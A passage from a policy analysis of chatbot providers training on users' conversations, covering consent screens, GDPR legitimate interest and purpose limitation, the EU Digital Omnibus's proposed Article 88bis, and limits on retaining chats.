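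An opt-out rule treats inaction as permission, which makes sense only if people know about the training and that they can refuse it. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week. Most did not know that providers could train on their data or that they could opt out. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers, who probably know more about online services than the average person.

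In a 2025 survey commissioned by the privacy campaign group noyb, only 7% of 1,000 Meta users in Germany wanted the company to train AI on their personal data. The group was fighting Meta's plans at the time, and some respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of the company. But even if the true figure were three times as high, including all users by default would poorly reflect what they wanted.

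Privacy notices don't ensure that users know about training. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 American adults, 56% said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them. So if a provider reported that 20% of its users had opted out, readers couldn't tell whether the other 80% agreed with training on their data or had never heard of it.

### How chatbots ask

When Anthropic changed its policy in 2025 to allow training on users' chats, it had to ask people who had joined under the opposite rule. From 28 August, Claude users saw a window about updated terms with a large black "Accept" button. Below the button, in smaller type, was a switch that allowed training on their chats, already set to "on". Users could put off the decision until late September, later extended to 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could continue.

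This was better than a setting buried in a menu because every active user saw the question. Users could also change their answer later. But the button that accepted the new terms also accepted training unless the user noticed the switch and turned it off. Under the Planet49 ruling, leaving the switch on could not count as consent. The people most likely to object were those who had picked Claude because it didn't train on chats by default, and they could lose that protection with a quick click.

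Research on cookie notices gives some idea of how much such a layout matters. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues found that only 11.8% of 680 British websites met minimum requirements they had based on EU law. When they tested eight designs on 40 participants, removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, and people may take more care over their chats than over cookies. Still, a neutral screen for Claude would have been easy to design, with one question about training, separate from the terms, and two buttons of the same size.

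Gemini users have to give up saved chat history to keep new chats out of training, though Google still holds those chats for up to 72 hours to run the service. Google therefore can't infer that everyone who leaves "Keep Activity" on approves of training. If it relied on consent in the EU, consent obtained this way would have trouble qualifying as either specific or freely given. OpenAI also tied chat history to training until it separated the two controls in 2024, so the bundling isn't technically necessary.

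There is some evidence that Gemini's users notice. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a language model to classify the risks people described in 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Each chatbot had its own pattern of complaints, and Gemini's was associated with privacy. People also tended to describe privacy problems as trade-offs between what they gave up and what they got. The posts run only to June 2025, Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and the association doesn't show that the history setting caused the complaints.

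At OpenAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides an opt-out for the whole conversation. The click probably feels to the user like feedback on one reply, but it may also cover forty earlier messages, including unrelated ones about a marriage or a medical test.

People who rarely rate chats are still likely to rate one eventually. Someone who has 100 chats a year and a 1% chance of rating each one has about a 63% chance of rating at least one that year (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People who have just had a bad answer to a serious question are among those most tempted to click thumbs-down.

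When a user rates a reply, the provider could easily keep the rating and leave the conversation out of training, or ask for permission first. Anthropic warns users on Claude's feedback form that submitting it sends the whole conversation, but they still can't report a bad reply without sharing the messages before it. Sending only the reply, or letting users choose which messages to include, would solve that, although engineers would often lack the context to understand what went wrong.

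### What a better screen would not fix

Even when a provider asks for consent neutrally, it asks only the account holder. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personally identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in WildChat conversations. People often translate letters, contracts and messages that somebody else wrote. The user's consent doesn't cover those writers, so a provider that trains on the chats needs a separate legal ground for using the writers' data, which will almost always be legitimate interest. With opt-in, a provider therefore has to weigh other people's interests for fewer chats, but it still has to weigh them.

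Timing is also a problem because users can't withdraw their chats from a finished model. Suppose a provider starts a training run every six months. A chat then waits three months on average, but a user who types one the day before a run starts has only a day to reconsider. A compulsory waiting period would help. If chats could enter training only after 90 days, somebody who shared too much during a crisis would have three months to delete the chat or change the setting.

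Repeated requests for consent wear people down. Cookie notices made refusing a routine annoyance, and many websites made accepting quicker. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined Google 150 million euros and Facebook 60 million at the start of 2022 because users needed several clicks to refuse cookies but only one to accept them. These cases show that officials can regulate how a choice is presented, at least when anyone can open the website and count the clicks, which is much easier than checking a training set.

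In October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on stricter rules for cookie notices. People could refuse with one click, and a website could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. The governments dropped a more ambitious proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, that would have let people set their preference once in their browser and required websites to respect it. A similar signal for AI training would spare people from finding a different switch in every chatbot. The one-click and four-month rules would suit training requests well, but the governments' position would also let companies train AI without asking for consent.

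A rule against penalizing refusal, like the one in the People-First Chatbot Act, would deal with bundling but is harder to apply to prices. A provider could charge everybody $20 a month and give $10 back to people who agree to training, which costs everyone the same as a $10 price with a $10 surcharge for people who refuse. WildChat's free access and OpenAI's free daily usage for developers who share their traffic are rewards of this kind. Banning rewards would also stop people who want to be paid for their data from selling it to the provider. But if rewards are allowed, the people who can least afford to turn down a discount would end up with the least privacy.

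Developers also worry that the people who opt in will not resemble everyone else. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users ask about a chronic illness and are half as likely as others to opt in. Their share of the training data falls to about 2.6%, and the next model learns less about the questions they ask. Kho and colleagues found significant differences between patients who consented and those who didn't, but the differences varied in direction and size. A developer therefore couldn't correct for them with a standard formula.

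This is a drawback of opt-in, but it isn't a strong argument for using everyone's chats by default. Developers already train on ratings from a small and unusual group of users, and OpenAI's flattering model in April 2025 shows that large amounts of feedback can mislead too. Developers can also pay contractors with chronic illnesses to write conversations, or ask users with those illnesses for permission to use their chats. Both methods cost more than using chats by default, but the people involved would know what they had agreed to.

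### Opt-out under legitimate interest

A provider that relies on legitimate interest doesn't ask users for permission, but it must meet all three conditions in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The provider or somebody else must have a legitimate interest, the provider must need the personal data to pursue it, and people's interests or fundamental rights must not take precedence over it. The guidelines concern scraping, but the same test applies to chats, and the EDPB had already applied it to AI models generally in Opinion 28/2024.

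Providers should easily meet the first condition. The opinion requires an interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative, and one of its examples is developing a conversational agent to assist users. "Improving our services" might be too vague, but "training our next chatbot to answer questions better" would probably be specific enough.

The second condition, that the company has no less intrusive way to reach its goal, is harder to meet. Critics can point out that providers already manage without most business customers' chats. The EDPB suggests synthetic data, filters and anonymization for scraping, and a provider could use all of these for conversations too. The provider would reply, as Cursor does, that real users are hard to simulate. That argument is weaker for old chats than for users' reactions to a current model.

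For the third condition, usually called the balancing test, Opinion 28/2024 directs regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect, how the company got the data, its relationship with them and the possible consequences. A sentence in a privacy policy isn't necessarily enough to make people expect their data to be used for training. Chatbot users have a direct relationship with the provider, unlike people whose websites a company scrapes, but they may also have told the chatbot things they wouldn't tell a friend. Ireland's Data Protection Commission notes that the balance needs particular attention when the data belongs to a child.

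The opinion mentions safeguards that can change the result, such as leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out unconditionally from the start. An unconditional opt-out goes further than the ordinary right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR, which applies "on grounds relating to" a person's particular situation. Under Article 21, a company must always stop when someone objects to direct marketing, but it can continue other processing if it demonstrates compelling reasons that override the person's interests.

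A woman whose unusual job would identify her in a de-identified chat has grounds to object that relate to her situation, while a man who simply doesn't want to help a large company build its products may not. Both can use the opt-out switch that most chatbots provide, which doesn't require a reason. But providers offer this switch partly to pass the balancing test, so they would have less reason to offer it if the test became easier. People named in someone else's chat also have the right to object, though few will know there is anything to object to.

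Health and other sensitive data present the most serious legal obstacle. A company can't use such data on the basis of legitimate interest alone. It also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, even one sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. A large collection of chatbot conversations will include health information. A provider could argue that its filters separate out the sensitive data, but a filter that detects the word "epilepsy" may miss a description of the symptoms.

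### The Cologne ruling

A German court considered some of these arguments in May 2025. Meta had announced in April that it would start training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts and comments by adults in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop it. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

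The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive way to pursue it, since nobody could fully anonymize that much text. In weighing users' interests, it relied heavily on the posts being public and already findable with a search engine. Meta had also told users in advance, removed some direct identifiers, and given people about six weeks to object or make their posts private. The court found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms combine people's data across services, because Meta was not linking the data of individual users.

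The court accepted that the training data would contain sensitive information, but reasoned that users had made their own posts public, which is one of the exceptions to the prohibition on processing such information. For sensitive details about other people, it held that the prohibition would take effect only once the person described asked Meta to remove them. This is convenient for AI developers and hard on third parties, who would have to discover the post before the law protected them.

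The ruling is of limited use to chatbot providers. The court made only a summary assessment in urgent proceedings and did not ask the Court of Justice for its view. Most importantly, nobody can find a private chat with a search engine, and the exception for information that people have published themselves doesn't apply. A provider could use the court's reasoning about the value of training and about advance notice, but it would have to win the balancing test without Meta's best argument, which was that the data was already public.

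### Article 88bis

EU governments want to settle part of this argument by amending the GDPR. The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission's draft, then numbered Article 88c, named legitimate interest as a legal ground for using personal data to develop and run AI. It also required safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right to object.

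The proposal's path through the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, was confusing. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, said the proposed article was unnecessary. If it stayed, they wanted more clarity on the assessment and the right to object, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In March, Latvia objected that a special rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026). In April, a new compromise text left out the article. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, turned out to be premature.

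Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reported that language on legitimate interest had returned by 21 May. In June it apparently remained outside the binding articles. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the reforms had largely moved into recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, and into EDPB guidance. In September a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations, again contained a full article, now numbered 88bis. According to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by ETUCE, the European teachers' unions, it omitted the Commission's exclusion for children and its provisions on transparency, using less data and the right to object.

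Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that some governments pressed for a right to object, and that the early October text included the one in Article 21. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria and Estonia shared Latvia's objection. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

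Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen explains that providers already often rely on this ground, but that its use for training is disputed, and that Article 88bis would write it into law. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all processing of personal data for AI, whatever its legal ground.

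Sensitive data would have a narrower exception, which would allow it in training data only if the company had not set out to collect it. If the company found any, it would have to delete it or, where this wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. It's hard to say how this would apply to chats, because a provider doesn't ask users for their diagnoses but knows that they will type them.

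The case for the article is mainly economic. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, expects the whole package to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Companies would also have one explicit rule across the EU, so they wouldn't worry that a regulator in one country would reject a legal ground that another had accepted. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative and one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

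noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, calls the plan a "digital expropriation". It made the charge when the draft leaked, in noyb's *KI* (2026), and repeated it after the October vote. In its reading, the law would assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, including the rights of those who have never been its customers. The article would also cover chats and posts that people wrote decades ago. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most, since few European ones hold as much data or have the money to compete.

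noyb's reading and Cornelißen's differ on whether the balancing test survives. Cornelißen concludes that it does, because the new article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, and the test is part of that provision. On the text, this seems the better reading, so noyb's claim that processing for AI would be lawful automatically goes too far. The ETUCE makes a more modest criticism that is harder to answer. If legislators single out AI as a legitimate interest, regulators and judges may presume that it has great social value and weigh the balance accordingly. A company would still have to do the assessment, but it would start with an advantage.

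noyb is right that the reference to Article 21 adds little where a company relies on legitimate interest, because the right to object already applies there. It could matter for processing on other grounds, such as a contract, where people currently have no such right. But the Commission had proposed a right to object without conditions. By falling back on Article 21, the governments would let a company refuse people whose objection doesn't relate to their particular situation, or override an objection for compelling reasons. For chatbot users, that is probably the most important difference between the two versions. Providers might well keep their switches, which are cheap and popular, but the law wouldn't clearly require one that works for everybody.

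A related change could remove these choices for some chats. The governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. Cornelißen reports that such data would not count as personal for an outside company that can't identify the people behind the codes. That company could train on pseudonymized chats without consent or a legitimate interest, and nobody could object. The provider that supplied the chats would still need a legal ground for doing so. Language models are now good at identifying people from ordinary prose, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how strictly regulators judged whether a company could identify the people in the chats.

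Rudl (2026) notes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany did so because it wanted an assessment of how the changes to cookie rules would affect the economy, not because it was defending privacy. It had earlier proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR.

None of this is law yet. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission until then. Salla shares the work with Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat who opposes weakening data protection. Ströbele Romero reports that Kaljurand "can't imagine" that doing so would make Europe more competitive. In early October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft. Until the institutions agree, a provider that trains on Europeans'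 chats by default still has to justify it under the present GDPR.

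## Purpose limitation

A provider with a legal ground for training on chats, such as consent or legitimate interest, must also respect purpose limitation, the rule that a company's stated reason for collecting personal data limits what it may do with the data later. This rule covers every use of conversations, including advertising and human review, whereas a training ban covers only training. But it is easier to get around than a ban, because companies write their own purposes and are the first to judge whether a new use fits them.

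### The rule in Europe and California

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits it from processing the data in a way that is incompatible with them. A new purpose can therefore be lawful if it is close enough to the original one.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR explains how to judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one if the person hasn't consented to it and no specific law provides for it. The company must consider at least five factors. *Further processing of personal data*, a page from Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, lists them as any link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data (especially its relationship with the person), the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.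 Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that the test becomes stricter as the consequences become more serious.

Most of these factors appear in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The working party was the joint body of EU privacy regulators before the EDPB, and it was interpreting an earlier law with the same basic rule. It concluded that a company can't make an incompatible use lawful just by finding a new legal ground for it. On that view, Article 88bis would not by itself let a provider train on old chats that it had collected only to answer people.

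California has a similar rule in the CCPA, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations (CPPA (2026)) fill in the details. They start from what consumers would reasonably expect, which depends on their relationship with the business, the kind and amount of data, how the business obtained it, how clearly the business explained its purpose, and whether the involvement of other companies is obvious. For example, people who install a flashlight app wouldn't expect it to collect their location.

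A business that wants to add a purpose must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to those expectations. Repairing faults in a service is strongly linked to providing it, while using data from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition is only weakly linked, and closely resembles what Everalbum did with its customers' photos. If a use fails the test, the business needs consent, and it can't make that consent a condition of getting the service.

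### One medical question

Suppose a man asks a chatbot why his left hand has started to tremble. The provider has told users only that it collects their messages to answer them. It now also wants to use the exchange for abuse detection, advertising and training a general model. Answering the question is the original purpose, so only the other three uses need a compatibility test.

| Factor | Abuse detection | Training a general model | Advertising |
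|---|---|---|---|
| Link to answering | Fairly close, since misuse can disrupt the service | Loose, since his answer doesn't depend on it | Weak, though ads may pay for the service |
| Context | Most people expect some checks | Many users don't know about it | He asked for help with a health worry |
| Nature of the data | Health | Health | Health |
| Possible consequences | Usually none, but a false alarm could lead to someone reading the chat | A small risk of memorization that is hard to undo | Ads or a profile could reveal his worry to others |
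| Possible safeguards | Automated scanning and short storage | Filters, removal of names, a delay and an opt-out | Excluding health topics |
| Likely result | Compatible | Disputed, but probably incompatible | Incompatible |

Training is the hardest case. The provider could argue that people who use a chatbot benefit when it improves, and that its safeguards make harm unlikely. A regulator could answer that someone asking about a tremor doesn't expect to be helping to build a product. If the question were about a spreadsheet formula instead, it would contain nothing sensitive, and training on it would be much easier to defend. A provider that took the test seriously would therefore have to sort chats by sensitivity, as China's rule on companion chatbots requires.

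Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. Fewer than 29% accepted its use for training, and only 5% accepted selling or sharing it for purposes such as targeted advertising. The survey measured what people find acceptable, which may differ from what they expect. If everyone learns that companies train chatbots on conversations, a provider can argue that users now expect it, even if most still object.

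When a use passes the compatibility test, the provider still needs a legal ground for it and, for health information like the man's tremor, one of the exceptions for sensitive data.

If the provider instead lists all four uses before the man types anything, training is one of the original purposes under EU law, so the compatibility test doesn't apply. The provider must still describe the purpose specifically and have a legal ground, but it doesn't have to show that training is compatible with answering his question. The main chatbot providers already mention training or improvement in their policies, so the test matters mostly for chats they collected before announcing a use and for uses they never mentioned.

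California closes part of this gap by requiring even the original purpose to match what consumers reasonably expect. According to a summary of the agency's reasoning on the legal site JD Supra, a business needs opt-in consent for an incompatible purpose, and giving notice isn't enough. But the regulations also direct businesses to consider whether a new purpose is on the CCPA's list of business purposes. That list includes improving a service, internal research for technological development and some kinds of advertising, so a provider would probably rely on it to defend training.

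### Uses that a training ban would miss

A training ban has to define training, which leaves room for disputes about test sets, statistics and synthetic data. Purpose limitation avoids most of these disputes because the GDPR covers almost anything a company does with personal data. A company would need a purpose for asking a model to write a fictional chat based on the man's question, saving a note about his tremor, showing his message to a contractor or passing it to a sister company.

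A strict regulator could therefore use purpose limitation against several practices that a ban would permit. If a provider collected chats only to answer users and keep the service safe, it couldn't use them to choose ads without consent. It also couldn't pay people to read them for product research. The GDPR also lets a company keep identifiable data only as long as its purposes require, so fewer purposes should mean shorter storage. Purpose limitation doesn't prevent theft, though, and courts can still order a company to hand over chats that it collected for another purpose.

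### Decisions so far

Regulators have mostly challenged chatbot providers over their legal grounds for using personal data and their poor explanations of that use, so there are few decisions on purpose limitation and AI. The most relevant decision is about the chatbot Iruda, which Scatter Lab built from messages in its other apps. South Korean law also prohibits companies from using personal information beyond the purpose for which they collected it, and the country's regulator penalized Scatter Lab partly for breaking this rule.

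In 2022, Italy's Garante found that Clearview AI, an American company, had broken GDPR rules, including purpose limitation. Clearview had collected photographs of faces from the web for a facial recognition service it sold to police. The Garante fined it 20 million euros and ordered it to delete its data on people in Italy. Clearview argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, so the decision shows how little a European regulator can do about a company with no European offices.

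In July 2025, the medical website Healthline agreed to a $1.55 million settlement with California's attorney general, as Inside Privacy reported. The attorney general alleged that Healthline had continued to send readers' data to advertisers after they opted out. Some of the data consisted of article titles that suggested a particular diagnosis. The complaint also alleged a breach of California's purpose limitation rule, even though Healthline's privacy policy disclosed that it shared data for advertising, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) points out.

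No judge ruled on that argument because the case settled, and the settlement became final on 28 July, according to Goodwin's *CA AG’s $1.55M Healthline Settlement* (2025). But a chatbot provider that passed questions like the one about a tremor to advertisers would be harder to defend than Healthline was, because such a question reveals more about the person than the title of an article would.

### Vague purposes and general-purpose models

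The Article 29 Working Party held that a purpose must be detailed enough to show which uses it includes and which it doesn't. It gave "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples that are usually too vague. "Improving our services" has the same problem, because a provider could claim that it covers correcting an answer about a tremor, training the next model and testing which ads people click.

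The working party warned that long, legalistic descriptions of purpose can leave people less informed, and recommended a short notice with a link to more information. It also said that a misleading notice doesn't make a use of data lawful, and that regulators should in that case work out the real purpose from the facts, but they have to investigate first.

Companies usually face no such investigation. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) calls the GDPR's rule "rather toothless". One of its main criticisms is that companies judge for themselves whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. It also criticizes the exception for consent, because people often agree to new uses without a real choice.

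General-purpose models make the problem worse because a provider can't list everything a model will eventually do. A stated purpose of "training a general-purpose model" rules out almost nothing. In 2024 guidance, France's CNIL suggested that developers name the type of model and the capabilities it could have, such as answering questions, translating and summarizing. This is more informative, but the man with the tremor still couldn't tell from it whether the model would one day help an insurer assess claims.

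The UK's ICO deals with this partly by treating the development of a model and the building of an application on it as different purposes, each of which needs its own justification. It kept its position on purpose limitation after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response*. The ICO also holds that a developer is responsible in its own right if it uses business customers' data to improve its products, even when the customers benefit. A developer therefore can't treat that use as part of the service it provides to them.

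### Rewriting the policy after collection

A company can also try to change the purpose after it has the data. In a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using data for AI training and tells customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

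Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) notes that the FTC took a similar view two decades earlier. It accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, of changing its privacy policy without notice or consent to share customers' data. Under the 2004 settlement, Gateway could not apply such changes to data it already held unless customers opted in. It also gave up the $4,608 it had earned by renting out their details.

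The warning created no new rule, and it targets secrecy and broken promises, so a company can still announce openly that it will train on future chats. The technology news site VentureBeat argued that the warning also came late, since Google had changed its privacy policy in July 2023 to cover training AI on public information. Companies have continued to widen their terms. Christakis reports that in January 2026, X expanded its definition of users' "Content" to include prompts and outputs, over which it claims a broad licence.

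Anthropic's 2025 change was much more open, because it asked users to choose and excluded old chats from training unless users resumed them. But someone who returned to a 2024 chat to ask one more question could bring the whole conversation into training, including messages written when Anthropic didn't train on chats by default. EU law should protect those older messages better than American law does. The working party held that companies must specify their purposes no later than the time of collection, so a new policy doesn't change the purpose of old data. Without valid consent, the provider would still have to pass the compatibility test.

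### Data that moves between products

A large company can use a chat for new purposes without sharing it outside the company. Gemini can exchange data with Google services such as Maps, Gmail and Photos to carry out a request, and some of these connections work automatically. Christakis found that Google warns on its help page that this data may concern race, religion or health, and that Google uses it to draw conclusions about users and the people around them. The service that receives the data handles it under its own policy.

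Grok's data rules are even less clear to its users. X may share their posts and Grok conversations with xAI, which acquired X in March 2025. The policy that applies depends on whether a person opens Grok inside X or in xAI's own app.

The law doesn't treat all of a company's products as one purpose. California's regulations recognize that people may not expect a business to use their data for a different product or a subsidiary. But outsiders can rarely see data moving between two parts of the same company. Christakis recommends telling users at the moment a chatbot shares something with another service, and letting them stop it. This would help the man with the tremor if Gemini were about to search his email for appointments. It would help less with transfers that happen long after the conversation, when there is no good time to notify him.

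### The research exception

Article 5(1)(b) makes an exception for scientific research, among other purposes, but lawyers disagree about how much it permits. *Purpose compatibility*, guidance from the EU-funded project PANELFIT, describes a stricter reading, under which the company must still consider the Article 6(4) factors and whether people could reasonably expect the research. On the more generous reading, research with suitable safeguards is automatically compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected.

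AI developers could benefit from the generous reading because the GDPR's introductory text describes research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A provider could try to present most of its model training as research. A Seoul court rejected a similar argument from Scatter Lab. The European Commission wanted to settle the European dispute in researchers' favour, with a definition of research in its Digital Omnibus proposal that doesn't exclude commercial aims.

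*Data protection and privacy*, Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaces Article 6(4) in Britain with a new Article 8A. The five factors remain, but scientific research that meets certain safeguards counts as compatible without weighing them, and the Act's definition of research includes commercial work. This exception doesn't apply to data that a company collected with consent. A provider that asked its British users for permission would therefore have less freedom to reuse their chats for research than one that relied on legitimate interest. Both providers would still need a legal ground, because under the Act compatibility alone doesn't make a use lawful.

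### Binding a model to a purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want purpose limitation to apply to models as well as data. They give the example of a hospital that records psychiatric patients' voices, with their consent, and trains a model to recognize depression. The hospital anonymizes the recordings and the model, then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings of applicants' phone calls. The GDPR stops protecting the patients' data once it is anonymous. It protects the applicants, but they may have to consent to the analysis to get insurance.

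Under the proposal, anyone could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. A company that obtained a dataset from someone else would have to find out and prove why the original owner had collected it, even if the data had since been anonymized. The insurer could neither use the hospital's model nor train its own on the hospital's recordings. Research would keep its privileges, but the models and datasets it produced would have to stay in research.

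Developers would also have to assess how others might misuse a model. If they found a high-risk use, they would have to register the model in a public database and get a regulator's permission before publishing its weights. The regulator could instead require them to keep the model on their own computers and give others access only for suitable purposes.

This proposal addresses a harm that a training ban would mostly not prevent. The applicants' voices were never in the training data, so a ban on training with their data wouldn't stop the insurer from drawing conclusions about them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that whoever holds such a model has power over people who had no part in creating it, and that regulators should control that power before anyone uses it.

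The obvious objection is that the rule can't work for chatbots. A model trained on web pages, licensed books and users' chats uses data collected for thousands of different purposes. Read literally, the proposal would allow only uses that fit all of them, and there may be none. If developers could instead state a purpose as broad as "assisting users", the rule would restrict very little. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reduce the first problem by requiring purposes to be compatible rather than identical. Their registration system partly addresses the second, because a regulator could forbid particular high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, without listing every permitted one.

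Another objection is that the rule would block useful discoveries. For example, doctors might find that the hospital's voice model also detects an early sign of Parkinson's disease. A regulator would probably accept this new use as compatible with medical care, but smaller developers might not risk it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limits protect research in the long run, since patients are less likely to volunteer their data if it might end up with an insurer.

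Enforcement is a harder problem because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy and adapt them, and a regulator may never learn for what purpose. Requiring developers to host risky models themselves would give regulators someone to hold responsible, but it would also leave developers in control of access, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of limiting their power.

The argument depends partly on the assumption that the law generally doesn't treat a trained model as personal data. That assumption became weaker in December 2024, when the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The GDPR's existing rule may therefore already apply to some of them. It still wouldn't apply to the hospital's model if the hospital had properly anonymized the model.

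### Separating operation from improvement

Christakis proposes a smaller change that providers could make without new legislation. They would separate product analysis, safety work and training in their explanations and in users' settings, instead of using "improvement" as a general label. The man with the tremor could then let the provider analyse how often its chatbot crashes while keeping his question out of training.

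For the most sensitive subjects, his proposed "Sealed Mode" would go further. A chatbot could remember the tremor only in later conversations about health, and the provider couldn't use it for training, advertising or the chatbot's general memory.

Providers could object that operating the service and training overlap. If the chatbot gives the man a dangerous answer about medication, an engineer who reads the chat to correct the fault is operating the service. If the engineer then adds a corrected answer to the fine-tuning data, that work becomes training. Safety classifiers cause a similar difficulty, because providers train them on conversations to protect users. But an imperfect distinction can still be useful. A provider could let engineers read a reported chat to find the fault, and ask permission before copying any of it into a training set.

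A Danish decision suggests that regulators can enforce this kind of separation. In January 2024, Denmark's data protection authority ruled that schools could share pupils' data with Google to provide its education software and keep it secure, but not to develop new features or improve products such as the Chrome browser. It ordered 53 municipalities to comply. The decision concerned legal grounds and did not involve chatbots, but the authority treated improvement as a separate use.

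More settings could also overwhelm users. Christakis wants only a few clear controls, and accepts that his recommendations need testing and may involve costs or reduce a product's quality. Separate switches would change little, though, if they were all on by default.

The greater weakness is that a provider could classify the data uses it prefers under whichever category users can't refuse. For instance, it might describe personalized advertising as part of operating a free service. A regulator would then have to decide whether the service really needs it, which is the same judgement companies are already supposed to make about themselves under purpose limitation.

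## Limits on storing and reading conversations

If a provider stores a conversation in readable form, the provider, a thief or a court can later find a new use for it. Limits on storing and reading conversations apply regardless of purpose, so they don't depend on how a law defines training or how a company words its purposes. They range in strength from a deadline for deletion to measures that leave the provider unable to read the conversation at all.

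### Retention caps

A retention cap requires a provider to delete conversations after a set period, which leaves fewer for a thief or a litigant to obtain. It doesn't protect conversations not yet due for deletion, and an intruder who goes unnoticed for a year can copy each new conversation as it arrives.

The People-First Chatbot Act, the House bill that would restrict training, would bar providers from keeping a chat log for more than five years unless another law requires it or the provider needs the log to comply with the bill itself. This limit is generous and would mainly stop providers from keeping chats forever. Anthropic already stores ordinary chats on its internal systems for no more than five years, and ChatGPT opened in November 2022, so its first conversations would not reach the limit until November 2027.

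The cap would also delete conversations that users wanted to keep, because the bill has no exception for them. Users would have to request a copy first, as the bill entitles them to do. But the cap may not cover what a provider derives from a chat. A safety score isn't clearly a record of what the user typed or what the chatbot replied, so Anthropic could argue that it may still keep its scores for seven years.

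Users could also have their chats deleted sooner by asking. The bill lists no exceptions to the provider's duty to delete them, not even for legal obligations, so a provider under a court order to preserve deleted chats, as OpenAI was in 2025, would have conflicting duties.

Exceptions can matter more than the standard retention period. If Anthropic's software flags a harmless chat, the company may keep it for two years instead of 30 days, and the chat is also among those that staff are most likely to read.

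### Zero-retention contracts

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores no conversations. Its servers hold the prompt in working memory while the model writes a reply, then discard both. The provider still needs billing records, such as the time and length of each request, but these don't have to include the text of the conversation.

Zero-retention terms kept some OpenAI API customers' chats out of the 2025 preservation order, but they don't stop the customers from keeping copies. If a clinic uses a note-taking app whose developer has a zero-retention contract, the clinic and the developer may both store every conversation. The contract also can't cover features that depend on storage, since a model can't use a file uploaded last week unless someone has kept it.

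Customers mostly have to trust providers to follow limits on storing and reading conversations. Providers still receive readable text and can scan it, and outsiders can't tell whether a server discarded a prompt. Providers can also change their terms, as Anthropic briefly did in 2026.

Consumers can't normally get these contracts, and the nearest thing most chatbots offer them is a temporary chat. Christakis and Swire (2026) point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that OpenAI still receives temporary chats in readable form and can hold them for up to 30 days, during which it can check them for misuse and may have to hand them over.

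### How a provider can process a chat without reading it

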